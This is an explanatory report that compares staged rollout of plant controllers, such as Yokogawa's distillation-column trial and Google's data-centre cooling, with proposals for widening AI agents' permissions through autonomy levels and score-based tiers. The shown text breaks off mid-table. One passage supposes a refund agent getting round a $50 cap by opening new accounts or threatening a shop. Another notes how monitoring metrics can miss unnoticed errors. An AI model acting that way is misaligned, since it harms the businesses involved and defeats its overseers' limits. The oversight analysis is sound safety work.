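# Lessons from staged process-control rollout for granting autonomy to general AI agents

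## What is staged rollout in a process plant, and what would it be for an AI agent?

Staged rollout means giving a new controller authority over a running process in steps, with engineers collecting evidence at each step before they allow the next. Refineries, chemical plants and large cooling systems work this way because a bad control decision can damage equipment or injure people, and because the plant usually has to keep producing while the new controller is being tested. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would widen AI agents' permissions in a similar way. Whether the practice works for AI agents depends on details of plant control that can be illustrated with a single piece of equipment.

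### The layers of control on a distillation column

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. For example, it can separate benzene, which boils at about 80 °C, from toluene, which boils at about 111 °C. The mixture enters partway up the column. A steam-heated boiler at the bottom sends vapour upwards, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. Part of that liquid, called the reflux, runs back down over a stack of trays. On each tray, the rising vapour meets the falling liquid and leaves slightly richer in benzene. Nearly pure benzene comes off the top and nearly pure toluene off the bottom.

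The temperature on a tray in the middle is a quick, cheap indication of how well the separation is going. Suppose the operators want 95 °C there. That target is the setpoint. A sensor measures the actual temperature, and a valve on the steam line changes it. A feedback loop joins the two: every second or so it subtracts the measured temperature from the setpoint to get an error, e, and moves the valve to the position

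u = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. A controller with these three terms is called a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), and engineers tune it by choosing the three constants. The controller holds one number steady, and its formula contains nothing about benzene, purity or the price of steam.

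In many plants, a supervisory controller chooses the 95 °C setpoint, usually by a method called model predictive control. The controller uses a model of how each setpoint affects each measurement. At every step, it computes the series of future setpoint changes with the lowest predicted penalty, sends only the first change, measures again and repeats. For the column, the penalty might combine steam use with any shortfall in purity. Engineers also set hard limits. For example, the setpoint might have to stay between 93 and 97 °C and change by at most 0.2 °C per step. The cap on the change per step is called a move limit.

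The supervisory controller normally doesn't move the valve directly. ABB Review (2014), the journal of the automation company ABB, describes the typical arrangement, in which the predictive controller sends setpoints to the PID controllers beneath it. In ABB's traditional installations, the predictive controller ran on a separate server, outside the plant's main control system. So if the server stops, the PID loops can keep holding the last setpoints they received, and an operator can enter new ones. The PID loops and the operator together are the prior controller, the simpler control that ran the column before and can take it back at any time.

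The safety instrumented system is separate from all this, with its own pressure sensor, logic and steam shut-off valve. When the pressure passes a dangerous limit, it cuts the steam, whatever the other controllers are computing. It doesn't optimise anything, and a fault in the supervisory software should not affect it.

Each control layer can work only as well as the one below it. A single advanced control application may rely on dozens or even hundreds of inputs and outputs, according to an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). In the article's example, a badly calibrated level gauge sticks at 20% while the vessel keeps emptying. A supervisory controller that reads this gauge would compute sensible moves for the wrong level.

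### From offline test to closed loop

Before a supervisory controller runs on the column, engineers repair sticking valves and faulty instruments and retune the PID loops. They then make small changes to the running column, record how it responds, and fit the model to the data. They first test the controller offline, on a simulated column.

Shadow mode comes next. The controller reads live measurements and computes setpoints without applying them. Engineers compare these setpoints with what the operators did. They can catch broken data links and absurd recommendations, but they can't observe how the column would have responded to the controller's setpoints.

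In advisory mode, the controller recommends setpoints and a person decides whether to apply them. The *Industrial AI Data Readiness Guide* from TwinThread, a vendor of industrial AI software, splits this mode into two stages. For the first weeks, the recommendations only appear on a screen, where operators compare them with current conditions. Later, an operator can approve a recommendation and send it straight to the control layer with a single click, so approving a setpoint takes less work than checking it.

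Then engineers close the loop, so that the controller's outputs take effect directly and it responds to the results. At first it might move only the tray temperature setpoint, between 94 and 96 °C, while the operator still controls the reflux. If that goes well for long enough, engineers add the reflux, then the column pressure, and widen the limits towards the full operating envelope, the range of conditions within which the column may run.

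Four practices in this sequence are candidates for use with AI agents:

- Graded authority: engineers widen what the controller may do as evidence comes in, and narrow it again if the evidence turns bad.
- Trials without authority: the controller runs on simulated or live data before any of its outputs can affect the process.
- Bounded actions: limits on range and step size keep any single mistake small.
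- A prior controller always ready: the older, simpler control stays in working order and can take over at once.

### How conventional advanced control went through the steps

Engineers call the layer above the PID loops advanced process control. In *Advanced Control for the Plant Floor*, Ford dates its start to the 1960s and describes slow and somewhat painful development in the 1970s. It flourished in the 1980s as digital control systems spread, and matured in the 1990s, when model predictive control became the preferred method.

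IT/OT Insider's *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, an essay in a newsletter about industrial computing, describes this history as a "trust ladder" with four phases. In the 1970s, petrochemical engineers ran simulations that took hours on mainframes and used the results as extra information. From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, faster computers ran alongside the control system and proposed changes in real time, such as raising a temperature by 5 °C. Most operators overrode them at first. In the 1990s, the software began to change process settings directly, within narrow bounds. The models then drifted away from the real plants, and engineers found that a closed loop's model needs continuous maintenance. Since the 2000s, by this account, advanced control has run day and night on thousands of units, and operators can still override it. Getting from an interesting idea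 to a trusted closed loop took almost 30 years.

That calendar is probably too tidy. The essay cites no sources for it, and it doesn't fit the record of early installations well. A table from Qin and Badgwell's 2003 survey of industrial practice, reproduced by Rawlings in *MPC*, dates the first application of IDCOM, one of the earliest predictive control packages, to 1973, about a decade before the ladder's recommendation phase begins. The phases more plausibly describe how one installation gains its operators' trust than a timetable for a whole industry. Predictive control did become widely used, though. The same table counts 4,542 applications, 1,985 of them in refining.

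Engineers fit a learned controller's behaviour to data, or a program finds it by trial and error. Conventional predictive control is only halfway to this, because its model comes from data but people write out its goals and limits. Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, has since taken more fully learned controllers through similar steps on a chemical plant, and Google has done so in data-centre cooling.

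In Smart Industry's *Autonomy is a journey, not a switch*, the ABB executive Pier Vittorio Rebba writes that advanced control already makes its own decisions within tightly defined process boundaries, while people still handle coordination across systems, exceptions, and commercial trade-offs. Rebba has products to sell, but admitting this limit runs against his interest as a vendor. The limit matters for the comparison because developers now offer AI agents for coordinating across systems and handling exceptions. ABB itself is piloting agents for this work, at what Rebba calls an early stage.

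### Agents, tool calls and permissions

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. A tool call is a short structured text in which the model names a tool and gives its inputs, such as "send email" with an address and a message. Software around the model carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, lists a typical set of tools: a web browser, a terminal for running code with limited network access, and connectors to services such as Google Drive. The terminal makes the biggest difference from a plant, because the supervisory controller on the column has only a handful of setpoints to move, while an agent with a terminal can write a program that nobody listed in advance.

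A permission is what an agent's surroundings allow it to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. A model may be able to fill in a payment form but have no way to pay because the software around it holds no card. Permissions can come from several places at once. In OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers agents for businesses, they depend on the workspace's app settings and the connected systems' access rules. These agents need human approval by default for actions that change something, but their builders can alter that default.

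OpenAI's Dots show how far such permissions now reach into private life. OpenAI launched these personal agents in September 2026 for subscribers on its $100-a-month plan and opened them to the $20 plan on December 2. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. It runs on its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot can fill in saved passwords with the user's permission and, in the United States, check out at a shop, though the user approves every purchase. For other actions, users choose what the agent does on its own, and they can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *How we build safety,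 security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules and a separate check before a Dot acts.

One of the company's own examples fits the plant sequence quite well. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. That is advisory mode. A full staged rollout for such an agent might look like this:

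| Step | Supervisory controller on the column | Agent that requests refunds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline test | Runs against a simulated column | Works through old receipts and a mock shop |
| Shadow mode | Computes setpoints from live data; none reach the column | Drafts requests from the live inbox; none leave it |
| Advisory mode | Operator accepts or rejects each setpoint | User accepts or rejects each request |
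| Closed loop, tight limits | Moves one setpoint within a range of 2 °C | Sends requests to one shop, for sums under $50 |
| Wider limits | Moves more setpoints, up to the operating envelope | Deals with more shops and larger sums |

The safeguards the table lists for the agent are weaker than they look. A $50 cap doesn't stop an agent with a browser and an inbox from pursuing a refund by opening a new account or threatening the shop with a bad review. A controller can move a setpoint by as little as a fifth of a degree, but an agent either sends an email or doesn't. And when the user switches the agent off, no simpler program takes over requesting refunds.

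Dots also differ from a plant rollout in what triggers wider permission. *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) describes an agent that starts with access only to its own virtual computer and asks for more when a task needs it. Voorhees found the pacing well done, but a plant engineer would wait for a good record on the last task before granting more access. OpenAI did stage the launch, but it did so by adding users, whereas a plant gradually extends one controller's authority over one process. The release went from the expensive plan to a test with selected $20 subscribers in November, and then to all $20 subscribers. OpenAI credits the early users with helping to make the product more reliable. Forlini also reports that the wider release had to wait for cheaper computing.

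### Who has drawn the comparison

A personal blog post by a former member of Microsoft's Autonomous Systems team makes the most direct link between the two fields. The engineer spent two years there applying reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to industrial problems. The post dates from the time of Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, early experiments in letting a language model set its own next steps, and the engineer doubted that agents built on the technology of the time would get beyond prototypes. Products such as Dots have since made that doubt out of date, but the post's lessons about deployment have held up better.

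The engineer acknowledges that the industrial work used simulations and numbers rather than text, and dealt with physical assets, but still draws some parallels. The post advises builders to write down, for every step of a task, what information the agent will have and which actions it can take. It also advises them to agree on a baseline and a definition of success before any test, since people change the criteria afterwards, even without meaning to. Even a good result doesn't show what would have happened without the agent, so a sceptic can always ask whether the batch was just an easy one. Statistics may not settle the question. In the engineer's example, a task comes up once a week and a fair test needs more than 100 samples, so the test takes about two years.

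Bounding actions requires knowing the customer's limits, which customers rarely state when asked. The engineer therefore showed them pairs of outcomes that their stated objective scored as equal. Someone objected only after seeing such a pair that a certain variable must not rise so fast. A move limit may exist only in an operator's head until a concrete case brings it out. Someone who gives an agent full access to an inbox presumably has unstated limits too, and probably more of them.

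The post also describes "stage-gates", which are points where managers must be persuaded to go ahead. Managers first agree to pay for a trial, then to run it, then to accept that it worked and put the system into production. The engineer focuses on how people come to trust a system, and they most wanted explanations and a system that calls for help when it can't handle a situation. People can trust a system more or less than the evidence justifies, so passing such a gate is little guide to how much harm the system could do afterward.

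IT/OT Insider's essay describes a ladder of authority for AI, from reading data to acting under supervision, and argues that AI must earn each rung as advanced control did. It places most industrial AI on the first rung, with first steps onto the second. The essay is about AI inside plants and doesn't discuss general agents. TwinThread sponsored it, and its one modern example is a TwinThread customer, Hill's Pet Food, which went from recommended start-up settings to closed-loop operation. The essay gives no figures for the improvement. It also relies on a contrast between ordinary computing, where a wrong prediction loses some revenue, and a plant, where it can kill people. That contrast holds for a shop's product suggestions, but less well for an agent with someone's passwords and a terminal.

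Beyond these two, few sources explicitly compare staged plant rollout with agent autonomy. The IEEE Computer Society has published a maturity model for agents in industrial control, which describes a slow progression from a passive dashboard to autonomous control. Like Rebba's article, it concerns agents that work in factories. Neither the blog post nor the newsletter essay reports an experiment on whether staged authority makes a general agent safer, and a systematic comparison of plant commissioning with agent permissions is hard to find.

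## How did real plants hand authority to learned controllers?

Yokogawa and Google have each published an account of handing part of a working plant to a learned controller. Yokogawa's controller took over two valves on a distillation column in Japan in 2022. Google announced in 2018 that its controller had taken over the cooling of several data centres. In both cases, people carried out the controller's proposals by hand before it acted directly. The two rollouts differ in what was ready to take back control and in why the companies let the controller act directly.

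### A butadiene column in Yokkaichi

The column belonged to JSR, a Japanese materials company whose rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Two valves had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible instead of steam. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the outside temperature. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall trying to automate the valves with the ordinary control system and with advanced process control. Neither worked, so operators set the valves by hand.

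These valves therefore had no working PID loops to take setpoints, and the learned controller would have to choose the valve positions itself, as a person had done before.

Yokogawa used Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement learning algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. FKDPP learns by trial and error which actions score well. Before the JSR project, Yokogawa had tried it on a training rig of three water tanks in 2019 and on a simulation of an entire plant in 2020, according to Yokogawa (2022). The two managers who set up the project, one from each company, had served together on a committee that wrote government guidelines for judging the reliability of AI in plant safety.

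The work began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulated column from the plant's design information, and FKDPP learned to control it. At this stage the controller had no authority over the real plant, so its bad decisions affected only the simulation.

The team then ran the controller against past operating data to check whether its control was stable and what it did when problems occurred. Next, they ran it on live data to check whether the product stayed within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. During this step, the operators typed the controller's valve values into the control system themselves, so they could presumably leave out any value they distrusted.

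Typing the values in produced evidence that old records could not. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, explain the difficulty. One standard way to estimate from old data how a new controller would perform is to weight the result of each recorded run by

w = ∏ₜ π(uₜ|xₜ) / π_β(uₜ|xₜ)

Here π(u|x) is the probability that the new controller takes action u when the plant is in state x, and π_β(u|x) is the same probability for whatever ran the plant at the time. The estimate gives more weight to runs in which the new controller would probably have taken the same actions. But most industrial controllers always take the same action in a given state. If the new controller would have chosen differently at even one step, w is zero and the run contributes nothing to the estimate. Human operators are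 less consistent, but their records still contain no result for a valve move that nobody made. Once the Yokkaichi operators typed in the controller's values, the team could see how the real column responded.

Direct control ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The controller first moved a valve on its own about 17 months into the 18-month project. Its outputs now went to the two valves through the plant's existing control system. The existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, stayed in force, as did the emergency shutdown equipment. The companies had also planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned. JSR, whose column was at risk, evaluated safety and so had a say in whether the controller was fit to run the column.

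Staff say the controller keeps the liquid within plus or minus 5% of the target level. That range describes the result on the column and doesn't limit how far the controller may turn a valve. The staff would like to reduce it to about 2%.

Yokogawa reported in its summary of the trial that the AI needed only monitoring and basically no human intervention, but the plant's staff remember more unease. During the 35 days, operators phoned one staff member several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was doing things with the valves that they hadn't thought of. They were presumably told no, since the run lasted the full 35 days. The same group of staff told Yokogawa that they weren't worried, because the plant had safety instrumentation and they could simply stop the AI and return to normal operation. Both accounts may be true, but the operators evidently didn't feel free to stop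 the AI without asking in a trial meant to show an unbroken run.

Returning to "normal operation" must have meant that operators set these valves by hand again, because the ordinary control system had never managed them alone. This fallback works as long as the operators stay in practice.

Yokogawa used data on how the first version of the controller behaved to build a revised version, which started up in April 2022 after a scheduled maintenance shutdown. The trial continued for almost a year, through outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C, and Yokogawa (2023) reported no problems. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. By then, it was using 40% less steam to hold the liquid level than manual control did.

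Yokogawa's accounts don't quite match on which version ENEOS adopted. The 2023 announcement cites as a strength that the same control model stayed in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown, but the later customer story describes a new version after the 2022 shutdown. The announcement may refer to the revised version or to a later shutdown. The difference matters because the 840 hours come from the first version, and neither account describes a second period of hand-typed values for the new one.

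Staff have since been working on another model and say that if it fails they can go straight back to the current one, so the fallback for a new learned controller is now an older learned controller with a longer record. The current controller's scope was the same two valves in the advisory step, in the 35-day run and after adoption. The only change was that there was no longer a person between the controller and the valves.

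### Google's data centres

Google started at the advisory stage. From 2016, a system recommended cooling settings, which data-centre operators vetted and implemented. In August 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that a new version was applying its own settings at multiple sites.

Every five minutes, the controller's cloud software reads thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. It then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy a set of safety constraints. It sends these actions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them again before applying them. This is close to the predictive control that refineries use, except that the model is a set of neural networks, and people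 still write the goal and the limits.

The operators pushed for the last step. They had learned some useful things from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment instead of less. But carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. That is a good reason to automate, but it is little evidence that automation is safe. The advisory stage, which ran from 2016 until direct control began around September 2017, must have given Google some evidence about safety. Gamble and Gao don't report how often operators rejected a recommendation, or what was wrong with the ones they rejected.

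They do list eight safety mechanisms:

- The AI estimates how confident it is in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- Each chosen action has to pass two checks, one against a list of constraints that the operators defined for the AI and one against the local control system's own constraints.
- The cloud software and the equipment on site stay in constant communication.
- Continuous monitoring looks for violations of the safety constraints.
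- If the AI does violate a constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.
- The switch is smooth, so that the handover doesn't itself cause a sudden change.
- Conventional rules and heuristics on site take over when AI control ends.
- A human operator can override the AI at any time.

Some of these safeguards depend on the AI more than others. The AI produces the confidence estimate itself, so an action it is confidently wrong about would pass. The local control system applies its own rules, so if one of them caps a water temperature, it blocks any setting above the cap, however the AI arrived at it. The fallback is also more robust than the one in Yokkaichi, because the on-site rules can run the cooling without an operator choosing each setting.

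Google deliberately limited the controller to a narrower operating range than it might have used, giving up some savings for safety and reliability. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured, but they don't say what evidence would justify doing so.

When direct control launched, the sites used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than they had before AI control. Nine months later, they used about 30% less. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to additional data. The number of training examples grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million over roughly the same period.

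I would be a little careful with that curve.

It plots a trailing twelve-month figure, so if the early points include months before the AI took over, some of the rise comes from those months dropping out of the window. A historical baseline also can't separate the controller's effect from other changes at the sites. Still, a rise from 12% to 30% is large, and it came before the planned widening of the operating range. Google kept retraining the model while the checks around it stayed in place, so any worse version would still have been subject to the same local constraints.

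### Deployments since 2025

Yokogawa's largest reported step since Yokkaichi is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. There, several learned controllers act directly on the unit that uses an amine solvent to remove acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) calls them "AI agents", but they are FKDPP controllers like the one in Yokkaichi, not language models that call tools. Engineers again trained them on a simulator and evaluated them before connecting them to the plant's control system and its safety functions.

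At Fadhili, unlike at Yokkaichi, the controllers' scope grew during the rollout. The companies introduced them in three phases, adding sections of the unit until the AI controlled the core process. In the first results, the unit used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and around 5% less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa published these figures while a detailed evaluation was still under way.

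Learned control is also becoming standard equipment. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of its main plant control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard. This version went on sale in Japan on 19 November 2026.

The chemical company Evonik Oxeno has limited its COMPAS system to advising operators. The system, in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, recommends efficient operating points on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision. According to Evonik's November 2026 description, engineers first checked a physical simulation against real operating data, then used it to generate more than a million operating scenarios. They trained AI models to reproduce the simulation's results in a fraction of a second. They used simulated scenarios because a plant's history covers only a small part of its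 possible states.

One use of COMPAS is in producing 1-butene, which also requires separating substances with similar properties. Plants like this often run with a safety margin on product quality, which uses extra energy, and COMPAS helps operators run closer to the specification. In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8%. So a plant can make measurable savings without closing the loop, at least where operators are willing to keep acting on the advice, which Google's operators had found tiresome.

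It is harder to tell whether the AI at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, advises or acts. In January 2026, Borouge announced that it had completed a proof of concept with the automation company Honeywell, building on trials in 2025 (*Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility*, 2026). In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced the product behind the project, Experion Cognition, as a platform that makes both recommendations and automated decisions. Honeywell's chief of process automation spoke of AI agents "actively managing process abnormalities".

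That sounds like closed-loop control, but Honeywell doesn't specify which valves or setpoints the system moved at Ruwais, within what limits, or whether an operator had to approve each action. The only performance figure comes from several pilots, where the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents. Such predictions would be useful to an operator even if the system had no authority. For Ruwais itself, Honeywell reports the potential to increase efficiency significantly, and Borouge plans further work to demonstrate the potential of autonomous operations. On this evidence, Ruwais is a live demonstration in which the system's degree of authority is unknown.

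### How much these accounts can support

Nearly everything known about these rollouts comes from the companies that built the controllers or run the plants. Companies have little reason to publish trials they abandoned, so the published accounts can't show how often a staged rollout fails, or at which step. Yokogawa's claim to a world first in 2022 is based on its own survey. The accounts also omit figures that would help other engineers judge the steps, such as how often operators overrode the controller or an interlock stopped it. Yokogawa lists the questions its team asked before closing the loop, but not which answers would have made them wait.

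These plants are unusual. Bloor and colleagues find a persistent gap between reinforcement learning's successes in simulation and its use in industry, and suggest that one cause may be the amount of trial and error many algorithms need. They don't count deployments, but they describe a few exceptions. One controller, which managed the acidity of open photobioreactors that grow microorganisms in sunlight, first learned from the recorded behaviour of a PID controller and then adjusted itself daily on the real process. Another, for an industrial distillation column, trained on the plant's historical records before fine-tuning online. Both learned first from how the plant already ran, whereas FKDPP in Yokkaichi started from a simulator.

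The survey also identifies a problem with the safety guarantees that learning can offer. A common method looks for the controller π that minimises an expected cost J(π), subject to

J_C(π) ≤ κ

where J_C(π) is the expected total of a second cost, which counts violations of a safety limit, and κ is the most that the engineers will accept. The constraint applies to an average. Suppose each overheating counts as 1 and κ is 0.01 per run. A controller that overheats the vessel once in every hundred runs satisfies the constraint exactly. Bloor and colleagues write that process plants typically need the limit to hold at every time step, both while the controller is learning and after engineers deploy it.

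Yokogawa and Google both relied on safeguards outside the learned controller. The Yokkaichi plant already had interlocks and shutdown equipment before the AI was installed, and in Google's data centres the local control system applied its own constraints to every action sent from the cloud.

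## What do current proposals for widening agents' permissions require?

Unlike the controller in Yokkaichi with its two valves, an AI agent has no fixed list of actions, so anyone who wants to widen its permissions in steps must first define a step. Some proposals define levels of autonomy and let people judge when an agent should move from one level to the next. Others set scores and thresholds that an agent must reach before it moves up. Most of these proposals date from 2026, and hardly anyone has tried them.

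### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that the user keeps. They imagine one agent that can browse, run code and write documents, and a user who asks it to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. The model and its tools stay the same at every level:

- L1, operator: the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search queries or completes code along the way.
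- L2, collaborator: user and agent share a plan, and the user can take over any of the agent's tasks.
- L3, consultant: the agent plans and does the work but asks for preferences and direction. The user can pause it and request changes.
- L4, approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- L5, observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

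These levels measure how much a person takes part. Feng and colleagues use a separate term, "agency", for how much the agent can act on. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it could run unattended all day. Levels based on the user's role describe the rollout in Yokkaichi, where only the operators' part changed, but not the one at Fadhili, where the AI took on more of the gas unit.

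Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent will behave at that level and no higher, and the outside body would check this with private tests. If a new tool or working environment invalidates the certificate, the developer has to apply again, though minor updates might be approved faster. A certificate scheme would at least require a decision on whether a revised controller has to repeat the advisory stage, which is unclear from Yokogawa's accounts.

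Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if its success rate reaches a threshold T, it counts as L5. Otherwise the evaluators repeat the tasks with a person who gives approvals, then with one who gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The procedure finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, but it doesn't measure what happens when the agent fails. With T at 95%, an agent that finished 95 of 100 tasks and deleted the user's files in the other five would rate L5.

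*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that rates what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do on separate scales.

| Level | Allowed autonomy (A1–A5) | Capability (C1–C5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person calls the agent for each local task | Returns results when called |
| 2 | The agent advises and people do everything | Reasons well enough to help with decisions |
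| 3 | The agent carries out multi-step work under supervision | Plans and calls tools for tasks that people define |
| 4 | The agent pursues a goal within fixed constraints, and nobody approves single steps | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | The agent runs operations under policies that people set beforehand | Monitors and adapts well enough to run a whole operation |

Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets the highest autonomy level they may allow. An agent rated C3, for example, can have A3 at most. They then assess the agent using the company's existing risk assessment and choose a lower level if the risk is too high. If the risk is too high even at A1, the team has to redesign the application.

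ExxonMobil has deployed two agents with less autonomy than their capabilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is rated C4 for capability but runs at A3, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but only advises, because a wrongly sized piece of equipment can't be taken back once it is down a well. Zheng and colleagues leave measured results to future work, so the deployments show that a company can hold an agent below its capability, but they don't yet show how much harm this prevents.

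At A3, an action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it or some means of limiting its effects. Zheng and colleagues give a commit to a code repository as an example of a reversible action and control commands to an industrial chemical process as an irreversible one. The second example, from a company that runs such processes, usefully corrects the plant analogy. Turning a valve back doesn't restore a spoiled batch or a damaged vessel. Plants rely more on small adjustments and interlocks than on undoing mistakes.

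The rule that a system's capability caps its autonomy fits plants less well. Yokogawa's controller doesn't plan or reason about open-ended goals, so it would probably rate C1, and a C1 system may run only when a person calls it. Yet the controller ran two valves by itself for 35 days. It could be given that much independence because it could do little else. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope, but their table of caps doesn't allow for this.

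Singapore has put similar ideas into an official framework for agentic AI, which it launched in Davos in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and revised in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

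The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space covers which tools and systems the agent can use, and whether it can change them or only read from them. For autonomy, IMDA adapts the roles of Feng and colleagues into four degrees of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes. In between, an agent might need approval only for critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. IMDA recommends rolling agents out gradually while monitoring them, and keeping human checkpoints for irreversible actions. This advice about pace is sensible, but IMDA doesn't specify what evidence would justify a company's next step.

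*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) likewise describes four stages, from assisted agents to "governed autonomy". It proposes that demonstrated reliability should drive each move between stages but sets no threshold for it. Its example, an agent that answers customers' emails, is an illustration rather than a deployment.

### The Digital Apprentice

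Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, do specify the conditions for giving an agent more autonomy. Their system learns how one professional works and earns authority separately for each skill. It begins by observing. After a set number of sessions, a person can let it write drafts in a sandbox (L0), and a supervisor reviews every draft. At L1, its drafts can take effect once a person approves them. At L2, it acts alone under monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions. This sequence is close to the plant's progression from shadow mode to advisory mode to closed loop.

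The main measure is the correction rate. For a window W of consecutive outputs from one skill, it is

ρ(W) = (1/|W|) · Σ c(x)

where |W| is the number of outputs in the window, and c(x) is 1 if output x needed a human correction and 0 if it didn't. To move from L0 to L1, or from L1 to L2, a skill must meet three conditions and get a person's authorization:

- C1, improvement: the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier, ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃).
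- C2, few remaining corrections: the rate is at or below a limit, ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ_corr.
- Q1, quality: at least a share p of the outputs in the window reach a minimum quality score. This applies only where a validated scorer exists.
- Authorization: a person explicitly approves the promotion, and the system records it.

Suppose an agent drafts refund requests, each window holds 20 drafts, and the agent needs 6, 4, 3 and then 1 correction in four successive windows. Its correction rate falls from 30% to 5%, so if the limit is 10%, it meets C1 and C2 in the fourth window. With p at 0.9, at least 18 of the last 20 drafts must also reach the quality score. A person then decides whether to widen the agent's permissions.

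C1 requires an agent's correction rate to be lower than it was three windows earlier, so an agent that never needs a correction can't be promoted, and neither can one whose rate holds steady at 2%. A plant engineer would welcome steady performance, and changing "lower than" to "no higher than" would fix the rule.

The system automatically demotes a skill when its correction rate passes a second limit or when its inputs differ too much from earlier ones. To return, the skill has to pass the whole gate again and get a new authorization. But the correction rate is easiest to measure at L0, where someone reviews everything. At L2, an error that nobody notices counts as an output that needed no correction, so the rate becomes less reliable as the agent gains authority. A reviewer who approves without checking causes the same problem at earlier levels, and Weber and Taneja recommend testing reviewers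 with planted errors.

Weber and Taneja's pilot doesn't test any of this. They ran 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, with one language model writing answers and another scoring them on six qualities, such as grounding and actionability. The average score was 0.717 when the system only retrieved passages from a body of professional material, and 0.957 when it had a structured account of the professional's method. When the requests moved to a new topic, the average fell to 0.930, then returned to 0.957 after the system switched to another way of composing answers. Weber and Taneja give no confidence intervals and took the scores before any human check. The pilot suggests that the system can detect and repair a drop in quality, at least as judged by another model. No skills were promoted or demoted, so the pilot can't show whether the gates let the right agents through.

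### One agent through the AWS tiers

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a post from Amazon's cloud-computing division, turns an agent's whole record into a single number. The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers the last 50 actions:

score = 0.25·accuracy + 0.20·safety + 0.20·consistency + 0.20·compliance + 0.15·efficiency

Safety here means staying within boundaries and using only permitted tools. Consistency means that the agent's use of tools doesn't drift, and compliance covers keeping to guardrails and reasoning before acting. The score places the agent in one of four tiers:

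| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Every agent starts here | Read and list, with two tools visible |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

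To enter a tier, an agent's score must stay at least 5 points above the tier's lower edge for an entire window. The agent drops out as soon as its score falls below the edge. This gap stops an agent near a boundary from moving back and forth between tiers.

The agent that requests refunds might go through the tiers as follows. The component scores are invented.

| Situation | Accuracy | Safety | Consistency | Compliance | Efficiency | Score | Result |
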